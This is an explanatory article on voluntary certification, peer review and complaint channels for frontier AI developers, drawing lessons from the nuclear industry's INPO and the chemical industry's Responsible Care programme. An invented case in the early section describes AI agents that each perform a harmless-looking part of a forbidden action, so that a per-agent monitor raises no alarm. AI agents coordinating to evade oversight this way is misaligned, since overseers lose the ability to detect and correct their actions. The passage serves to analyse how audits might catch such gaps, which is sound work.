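# Voluntary certification and peer scrutiny of safety practice among AI developers

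## What certification, peer review and complaint channels are

Certification, peer review and complaint channels are ways to check a company's safety practice when no law requires it. Nuclear plant operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have used versions of them for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now starting to use them. Self-regulation means that an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with or without government supervision.

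When a developer says that its new model is safe to release and that it has controls to catch the model if it misbehaves, hardly anyone outside the company can check either claim. The evidence is in test results, internal logs and records of who approved the release, all of which the developer holds. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that this leaves verification largely to the companies or to evaluators they contract to test the final product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed this outside testing at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user. A few got more, usually under confidential contracts negotiated one by one, and developers had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers did not name their evaluators.

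Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them, and raw technical records mean little to non-experts. Someone therefore has to examine this material on the public's behalf, and most of the disagreement is over who that should be.

### Who looks, at what, and who learns the result

A certificate is a certifier's written statement that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The certifier, a body separate from the developer, examines what the standard covers, within a scope agreed beforehand, and reports its detailed findings to the applicant. The public normally sees only the certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this trade, defines certification as third-party "attestation" and adds in a note that such a statement carries no legal guarantee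 of its own. A certifier can repeat its checks to keep a certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it.

In peer review the examiners come from other companies in the same industry, or from a body those companies run. They look at how one member actually works, and they know the work because they do it themselves. Their report usually goes to the managers of the company they visited and perhaps to the industry body, seldom further. (The ISO/IEC vocabulary has a similar term, "peer assessment", for something else: bodies such as certifiers checking one another before they agree to recognise each other's results.)

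In a complaint, a person who has already seen something wrong reports it to someone able to act, and nobody appoints an examiner. The complainant may be an employee, a customer, a rival or a member of the public, and the report usually concerns a particular event rather than a standard. Who learns of the complaint depends on whether it goes to a line manager, the board, a public authority or a newspaper.

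### Certifying a product, a management system or conduct

Certificates cover different things, and outsiders easily mistake one kind for another. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and civil society, lists organisations, personnel, systems and products among the things that can be certified. For AI safety, the useful distinction is between certifying a product, a management system and a company's conduct.

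A product certificate covers a particular model or tool. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, an examiner might test a system for three weeks through the ordinary programming interface and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This finding is useful, but it applies to one version tested in one way, and developers change their systems so often that it can mislead within days or weeks.

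A management-system certificate concerns an organisation's procedures for assigning responsibility for risks, keeping records, reviewing its own performance and correcting its mistakes. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the familiar examples of ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. The weakness of these certificates is that a company can follow orderly procedures in pursuit of a modest aim. The Certification Working Group found that early management standards for AI did not settle whether the procedures were meant to serve safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit, and argued that governments rather than standards committees should decide.

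An examination of conduct checks whether the company did what it had promised when it mattered. In another example from Brundage and colleagues, auditors reproduce the company's own capability tests and confirm that it followed its release gate, the checkpoint a model must pass before launch, for a particular deployment. This takes months instead of weeks because the auditors rely mainly on direct evidence rather than on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of the cost, which they call very uncertain, is a million dollars or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the lighter kind of audit. That is probably one reason outside assessors have mostly tested AI models and seldom examined the organisations that build them.

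### One missed class of incidents

An invented case shows how much depends on the route a concern takes. A developer uses its own computers to run hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. A monitoring system reads each agent's log separately and raises an alarm if that agent has done something forbidden. One engineer has noticed that no alarm sounds when several agents each perform a harmless-looking piece of a forbidden action.

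A product certifier would test the monitor against the types of incident listed in the standard. If the list includes split actions, the monitor fails and the developer has to repair it to get the certificate. But the monitor passes, without any dishonesty, if the committee wrote the list before anyone had thought of split actions.

The management-system certifier instead checks whether the company has a procedure for recording and correcting the monitor's failures. It does, and the engineer's report is in the queue, marked medium priority and scheduled for next year. A demanding certifier might object to the date, but a less demanding one would take the entry as proof that the procedure works.

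An auditor of conduct could take a sample of old logs, work out by hand which of them should have set off an alarm, and compare that with the alarms actually raised. This is the route most likely to expose the gap without the engineer's help, provided the sample includes agents that worked together. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit of this depth can miss problems in whatever the auditors did not sample. The finding could then be softened as it is reported. The same paper recommends that companies get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, that the board and relevant executives receive the full report, and that the public receive a summary. These steps are reasonable, but at each one "the monitor misses coordinated incidents" could become "coverage could be broader", which is presumably why the paper calls for the auditor to attest that the summary is fair.

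Peer reviewers might find the gap fastest. An engineer from a rival developer may recognise it in an afternoon, and may also know how to fix it, because their own company's monitor had the same fault. The managers who receive the report decide whether to fix it. If they do nothing, the reviewers have little reason to press them, since their own company may be reviewed next, and outsiders never hear about the gap.

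The engineer who first noticed the problem can complain to a manager, but a manager with a launch to meet may not pass the complaint on. If the engineer can also write to a board committee or a public authority, and is safe from dismissal for doing so, the manager no longer decides alone what happens to the complaint. A customer could complain too, but only after suffering some harm, and probably without knowing that a monitor was involved.

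### What gives a check its force

Accreditation is the formal confirmation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service usually grant it, and their authority can come from government or from the market's acceptance. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which linked these bodies, closed on 1 January 2026, and its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

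In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, independence means freedom from another party's control, and impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A rival's engineers are independent of the company they visit, but they may not be impartial, because they may have reasons to treat it kindly or harshly. A consultant whom the company hires and directs is not independent, and ISO/IEC classes that consultant's work as the company checking itself. For a separate firm, the usual problem is money. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still hope for next year's contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that other fields treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, a specialist AI auditor could find it hard to stay below that threshold.

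A sanction is a penalty for a shortfall, such as public disclosure, a fine, a higher insurance premium or expulsion from the scheme. Withdrawing a certificate is a sanction only if some customer, insurer or investor cared about it.

A government backstop is a public authority that can step in with legal force when self-regulation fails. In American accounting, private firms audit listed companies, and an oversight board created after the collapse of Enron polices the auditors. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Courts are a weaker backstop because they generally act only after the damage is done. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some force in American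 negligence law, because judges ask what care was reasonable and not merely what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty by operating the tug without a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one.

Adverse selection is the tendency of a lax scheme to attract the members with the most to hide, because a company with a doubtful record gains more from a respectable seal than a company everyone already trusts. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* measured this among more than 500,000 leading websites. SiteAdvisor, a service that rated websites for safety, judged 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference persisted when Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* restricted the comparison to complex commercial sites. Certifiers' income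 may partly explain the difference. Edelman (2006) remarked that tough rules are unlikely where a certifier is paid for every certificate it issues but not for refusals.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither figure refutes the conclusion, since certified sites could still be worse than average after the weakest applicants were rejected. TRUSTe's stronger argument was that the seal covered the handling of personal information, not trustworthiness in general. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, on these figures, visitors were wrong to be less careful on a site because it had the seal.

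Companies in an industry have a shared reputation when the public judges them all by the worst one. Brundage and colleagues note that after the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years. A careful firm therefore has a reason to want its careless rivals examined, but also to want the findings kept private.

### The main AI bodies and schemes

By December 2026 the AI industry had, or was discussing, versions of all three routes:

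- The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which leading developers share safety practices.
- OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the nearest thing to peer review between rival developers.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI against which a company can buy a certificate.
- METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
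- The AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside assessors, has issued a standard called AEF-1 on assessors' access, independence and disclosure.
- The White House accord is a voluntary pledge by six companies, which, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026.
- California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, regulate auditors but do not oblige developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.
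- A federal AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, was under consideration in July 2026, according to Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*.
- California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, as noted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

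The names of these schemes reveal little about how strict they are. Six questions do more to separate them, and they apply equally to a nuclear plant and an AI company:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who pays for the examination?
3. What access does the examiner have?
4. Who sees the findings?
5. What follows a bad one?
6. Who can complain, and to whom?

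## Nuclear plant operators: peer review with consequences

American utilities inspect one another's nuclear plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board is mostly their chief executives. StoneTurn, a consultancy that reported on safety in the nuclear industry in 2011, knew of no other American industry with an organisation like it, and judged that in many ways INPO had as much leverage over the plants as the government regulator. That leverage comes from embarrassment and insurance premiums. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it is backed by a regulator that can order a shutdown.

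### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a combination of equipment faults, design weaknesses and human error. The accident killed nobody, but the industry lost much of the public's trust. Utilities later cancelled nearly 100 plants that were planned or under construction, according to 2010 testimony by INPO's president, James Ellis, which StoneTurn reprints. The presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the regulator's rules did not guarantee safety. The utilities founded INPO by the end of 1979.

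The utilities also hoped to escape stricter regulation, as Rees points out in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO that draws on well over 100 interviews. The title describes the utilities' position after the accident. Before 1979, each had kept largely to itself and run its reactors much as it ran its coal-fired stations. Afterwards, the owner of a well-run plant in one state could lose it because of carelessness at a plant in another, since voters and politicians were unlikely to tell the two apart. Each operator also has a financial stake in how the others behave because, under the Price-Anderson Act, a major accident at one plant makes every other operator liable for an extra premium, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance and AI.

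### How an evaluation works

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives a detailed public account of INPO's methods and studies INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time, INPO had about 400 employees and 26 member utilities, which ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Each utility contributed to the $99 million budget according to the number of reactors it owned.

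INPO fully evaluated every site once every 24 months, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other plants who joined for that one visit. These one-visit members could not come from the utility under inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that often weakens government inspection.

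The team spent two weeks studying data that the plant had sent ahead and two weeks on site. There it watched operators at work and on a simulator, and examined maintenance, training and how the plant handled its own mistakes. It then spent another week or two writing the report and reviewing it, partly with INPO's president. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to just tick boxes.

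The chief executive heard the findings in person, with the responsible managers in the room. The plant then had to say how it would address each problem. Poor performers got closer attention and offers of help, sometimes including staff from a better-performing plant. If a lesson was useful to others, INPO posted it on a private website without the plant's name.

INPO also graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference every November, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Ellis told the oil-spill commission that peer pressure was perhaps INPO's most effective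 tool.

INPO took some years to arrive at this system. At first it sent every report to every member, and some utilities did little about the findings. In the mid-1980s a group of senior executives led by Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, recommended tougher language and a numerical rating. INPO also began sending each report only to the utility concerned, so that people would talk more openly about problems. The other chief executives now learned the grade but did not receive the report.

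The grade affected what a utility paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual insurer, covers property damage and interruptions at the plants. Its staff could read the ratings at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charged lower premiums for the best-rated sites. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer how it would obtain equivalent oversight. The oil-spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss dropping the utility.

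The federal backstop is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, stations its own inspectors at each plant and can order a plant to shut down. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants, so a chief executive who ignored INPO risked intervention by the NRC.

### Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil-spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant in 1987. The correspondence suggests that INPO played a smaller part in the closure than the commission describes, and a larger part in what followed. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, on 11 January 1988. The letter survives because the company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

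In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance at the plant was declining. It told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and thought head office might overrule them if they did. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and Pate wrote to the chief executive in January 1986 that standards were unacceptably low. INPO gave the plant a 5. The commission says a 5 triggers a shutdown, but none followed. INPO sent a small team to check progress, and Pate met the two executives privately. After another evaluation that autumn, INPO raised the grade to 4.

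The NRC was worried too. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors and issued an assessment that criticised management's defensive attitude. In November the agency's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's management, without result, and then went to the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) says that investigators confirmed the information. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The engineers' complaint led to the shutdown, which came after more than two years of expert visits. INPO had warned repeatedly about lax supervision of the shifts,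 but Pate's chronology does not mention any INPO inspector catching an operator asleep. The company's own interviews later produced accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

INPO's influence grew once the plant was idle. In its recovery plan, the company mainly blamed the operators, but Pate thought head office was at fault. He told a board committee so on 28 August 1987. This was the first briefing of directors in his chronology, and it came more than two and a half years after INPO first warned the chief executive. The chief operating officer answered that outside consultants had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the consultants' president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company some weeks earlier.

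The NRC did not believe the company either. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that in September the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from him. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned its rating to 5. When the inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganised.

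In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He noted that the company had removed shift staff and the plant manager but apparently held nobody at head office to account. He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the NRC. Austin wrote in his covering note of 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and several other top executives eventually lost their jobs.

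Over 27 months, private warnings to the two most senior executives had not fixed the plant's problems. Ten months after the shutdown, much the same criticism helped force out the company's president. INPO had diagnosed the problem early and, it appears, correctly, and it had the standing to go over the executives' heads to the directors. But the directors now also faced an idle plant and an angry regulator, neither of which INPO could have created. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also faulted both plant and corporate management, so INPO was not alone in looking beyond the operators.

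The insurer's role is less clear. Since November 1984 the company had authorised INPO to send the insurer every evaluation report on the plant, yet Pate's letter mentions no higher premium and no threat to withdraw cover. There is little sign that insurance changed anything at Peach Bottom, though it may have mattered more in later years, when grades and premiums were firmly linked.

### The safety record since 1980

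Ellis's testimony includes the figures that INPO's supporters usually rely on. The typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none in the 2000s. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Plants' electricity output rose from 63% to more than 91% of what they could have produced by running continuously at full power. The shutdown figures are for the typical plant, not the whole fleet, for which StoneTurn put the average at 0.36 emergency shutdowns per reactor per year, still a very large improvement.

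Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator has belonged since the beginning and there are no non-members to compare with. Some of the improvement would surely have come without it. Government rules and enforcement became stricter after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, because a plant that keeps running sells more electricity, and their staff were gaining decades of experience with the same machines. INPO very likely spread good practice faster than it would otherwise have spread, at least because more than 13,000 people served on its teams and took home what they had seen.

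The figures also mostly count fairly ordinary events. A plant can go years without an emergency shutdown while a rarer and much worse failure develops.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Just before the discovery, the NRC had rated the plant in its top category. StoneTurn reports that later reviews by the NRC, Congress's auditors and the operator all concluded that the agency and the plant could have prevented the damage by following established procedures. The NRC's inspector general found that the cost of a shutdown to the owner could influence the agency's staff. INPO's regular evaluations had not prevented the damage either. Because INPO does not publish its grades, outsiders cannot easily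 find out whether its inspectors had been more worried than the government's.

The hearings that followed showed how a regulator can come to rely on a self-policing body. In 2004 senators asked the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, why the agency had no rule on safety culture, meaning an organisation's attitudes and habits in dealing with risk. Diaz replied that such a rule would come too close to managing the plants, and mentioned that INPO was working on the subject. If both bodies examine a plant, one may catch what the other misses, but this protection is weaker where the regulator leaves a subject mainly to the industry.

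Japan's operators had peer review too. They belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, and set up a national institute in 2005. Neither organization got the owner of Fukushima Daiichi to prepare the plant for a tsunami like the one that struck in March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the company and the regulators had known of the danger since 2006, and it blamed collusion among the company, the regulators and the government. Peer reviewers in Japan lacked the backing of a regulator that the company feared.

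### Secrecy and candour

People who live near an American nuclear plant bear part of the risk but cannot look up its INPO grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body the industry funds can be impartial. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, litigated for nine years over INPO's reports, and the case ended in INPO's favour in 1993. Rees obtained INPO documents for his book only because one member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency subject to freedom-of-information requests.

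INPO defends the confidentiality of its reports by arguing that staff will speak frankly to visiting peers only if their words are not published. Ellis testified that discussions became more open and candid after INPO restricted its reports. This is plausible, since an engineer risks less by admitting a mistake to a colleague from another plant than by admitting it to the public. But it is a better argument for protecting interviews and detailed findings than for withholding the grades.

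In 1985 the Sillin group, which included industry leaders, proposed that INPO publicly name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to StoneTurn, this was the group's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 a National Research Council committee went further and called for chronic poor performers to be publicly identified and threatened with the loss of their insurance. StoneTurn would leave publication to the utilities, as happened in 2010 with a low rating for the Columbia plant in Washington state.

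Peach Bottom counts against the argument for secrecy. For two years INPO's warnings stayed private, and the managers who received them kept their jobs. Confidentiality also failed to make the company candid. In December 1987 it refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators until Pate insisted.

### An INPO for AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) focuses on the nuclear industry's insurance as a model for AI. Trout argues that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation, yet no single developer has enough reason to prevent one. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would have good reason to inspect the companies it covered and to pay for safety research. Trout does not expect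 such an insurer to appear unless the law requires developers to buy the cover. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although that company did not fund the research. One difficulty with a mutual is that it may have to penalise its own members.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a policy paper from Oxford, compares nuclear power with aviation and draws four lessons from each. It concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can be important in AI because they use developers' own expertise and resources. Five of its seven recommendations are for industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the other two are for national regulators. Aviation suits the comparison because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from the others. It has also become far safer. The oil-spill commission reports that major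 accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. The aviation industry takes a direct part in official oversight, since the American regulator lets some engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on its behalf. That arrangement drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

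In 1979 most nuclear utilities had no competitors in the territories where they sold electricity, so they could lend engineers to one another's plants without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and a visitor who studies a rival's safeguards may learn something about how its models work. The oil-spill commission expected similar problems in the oil industry, where companies worried about trade secrets and accusations of breaking competition law. There are also so few frontier AI developers that removing a company's name from a report would hardly hide which company it described.

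An AI version of INPO would also lack the backing of a licensing agency, because American law requires no licence to train or release a frontier model. If a developer treated its peers' findings as Philadelphia Electric treated INPO's, the reviewers could complain to its board, but they could not count on a regulator having already halted its operations.

American reactors come in a small number of known designs and stay in one place, so an inspection every two years can keep up with them. An AI developer may replace its best model several times between inspections. INPO also had a fair idea from the start of what a well-run reactor looked like. Its first president had commanded the Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and it hired many people who had run reactors in the Navy. AI reviewers have no comparable settled practice and would have to agree on a standard while the systems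 they were judging kept changing.

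## Chemical manufacturers: a code without sanctions

American chemical companies began to police themselves ten years after the nuclear utilities did, and for much the same reason. The public blamed all of them for one company's accident. Their programme, Responsible Care, committed members to running safer and cleaner plants. It did not require outside checks until 2005, and the trade association said it had never expelled a member for falling short. Researchers have since found that members' toxic emissions fell no faster than non-members', and possibly more slowly, although the programme may have prevented some accidents.

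### What members signed

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made its Responsible Care code a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

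The association's 180 or so members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no standards for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

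Each member assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that these assessments had few consequences at first. Members had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and let one of its committees see the names of the slowest members. Directors and staff then urged those members to do more, and some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. A board member called the approach a velvet glove with no iron fist. Competition law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it limits the penalties rival companies can agree to impose on each other.

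From the mid-1990s, members could also volunteer for a peer review. Managers from the industry and someone from the local community checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who saw it. By July 2000, about half the members had undergone a review.

The Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, ran a cruder check in 1992, telephoning 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme obliged them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the check in 1998, just a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information, as Li, Khanna and Vidovic recount in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014).

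### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme against public records of toxic releases. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

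The list of chemicals includes both chlorine gas and food colouring, so the total pounds emitted would mean little. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report as an emergency. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each line of business and each year, they worked out how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size, and the company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

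Members started with worse scores than non-members. They also improved more slowly after 1990, by 0.045 points a year, when King and Lenox controlled for size, line of business, public visibility and starting level. This yearly gap is small compared with the standard deviation of companies' scores, which was 0.8 points, but over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation. The model explains only about 7% of the variation in yearly improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level.

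A second comparison included the years before the programme. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. From 1990, yearly reductions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among the association's members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, in which case Responsible Care did some good, but mostly at companies that had not joined.

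### Why members could do worse

One likely reason is adverse selection. Companies with poor records had more to gain from joining, because campaigners, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers are more likely to go after them, and after an accident a member could tell a court that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. This protection also gave them less reason to spend money on cleaner plants, which economists call moral hazard. Both effects depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad ones, and on the bad ones keeping their membership.

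Some members took the code seriously, which made the badge worth having and let laggards share the credit. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, gives Dow and DuPont as examples of companies with so much at stake in the industry's shared reputation that they would make the effort even if others did not.

The website seals described earlier seem to have attracted less trustworthy sites. The evidence that Responsible Care likewise attracted dirtier companies is weaker than it first looks. The companies enrolled in 1989 already belonged to a trade association that dated from 1872 and existed largely to fend off regulation, and most had joined it before Responsible Care existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They also emitted more than comparable non-members, but the link between membership and emissions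 was about half as strong, and King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones leaving.

### Were the joiners simply different?

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data don't capture. If members had older equipment, or made products that are harder to make cleanly, they might have improved slowly even without Responsible Care.

King and Lenox dealt with this by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any difference that stays constant over time. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies had joined or left. The comparison with the years before 1990 remained significant with this method. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

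Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that make a company more likely to belong to the programme but do not themselves affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, complying with Responsible Care then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. Dow's plant in Louisiana is therefore more likely to be in the programme, although nothing has changed there. By comparing plants that are in or out of the programme for such reasons, researchers can separate the effect of membership from the character of the companies that choose it. For companies with a single plant, they used whether the company had belonged to the association before 1989 and how common membership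 was in its line of business.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this, but it is a strong assumption for a company that can move its engineers between plants. The estimated effect also depends on the sample and the version of the analysis. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions, and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few.

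Both pairs of researchers relied on emissions figures that the plants reported themselves. If joining made a company count its emissions more carefully, its reported pollution could rise even if its actual pollution had not, and the New Jersey and Louisiana method cannot correct for that. It is therefore safer to conclude that the early programme failed to reduce toxic emissions than that it increased them.

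### Accidents

The best evidence for Responsible Care comes from the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. Their paper *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members may have run more dangerous plants. To allow for this, the paper used the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law already required it to control. The pollution code added little expense for companies with a high share, so they were more likely to join, but the share should not have affected accidents directly. The paper estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

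That figure is probably too high. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-members. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

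Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why a code without penalties might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and it depends largely on managers paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often means rebuilding part of a plant, with little financial return where the law does not require it.

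### Codes that expel members

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, had a stricter code of their own from 1991. Nash reports that their association suspended several members for missing the first deadline for a self-assessment, although all of them later complied and rejoined. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to let an outside firm check their policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. A distributor that failed its inspection instead had a year to fix the problems and pay for another visit. The association did not publish the names of the companies it expelled.

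The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and distributors were tired of a separate audit from every supplier. Manufacturers were also more willing to punish a distributor than a fellow member. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies in which all had started to demand more of their distributors, and a handful had stopped using those that fell short.

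In 2003 Lenox and Nash published a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. As Lenox summarises it, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. This fits the theory, but the study covered only four programmes, which also differed in many other ways. An association whose members are mostly clean may also find it easier to expel the rest. Lenox presents the link as speculation.

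### Outside certification after 2005

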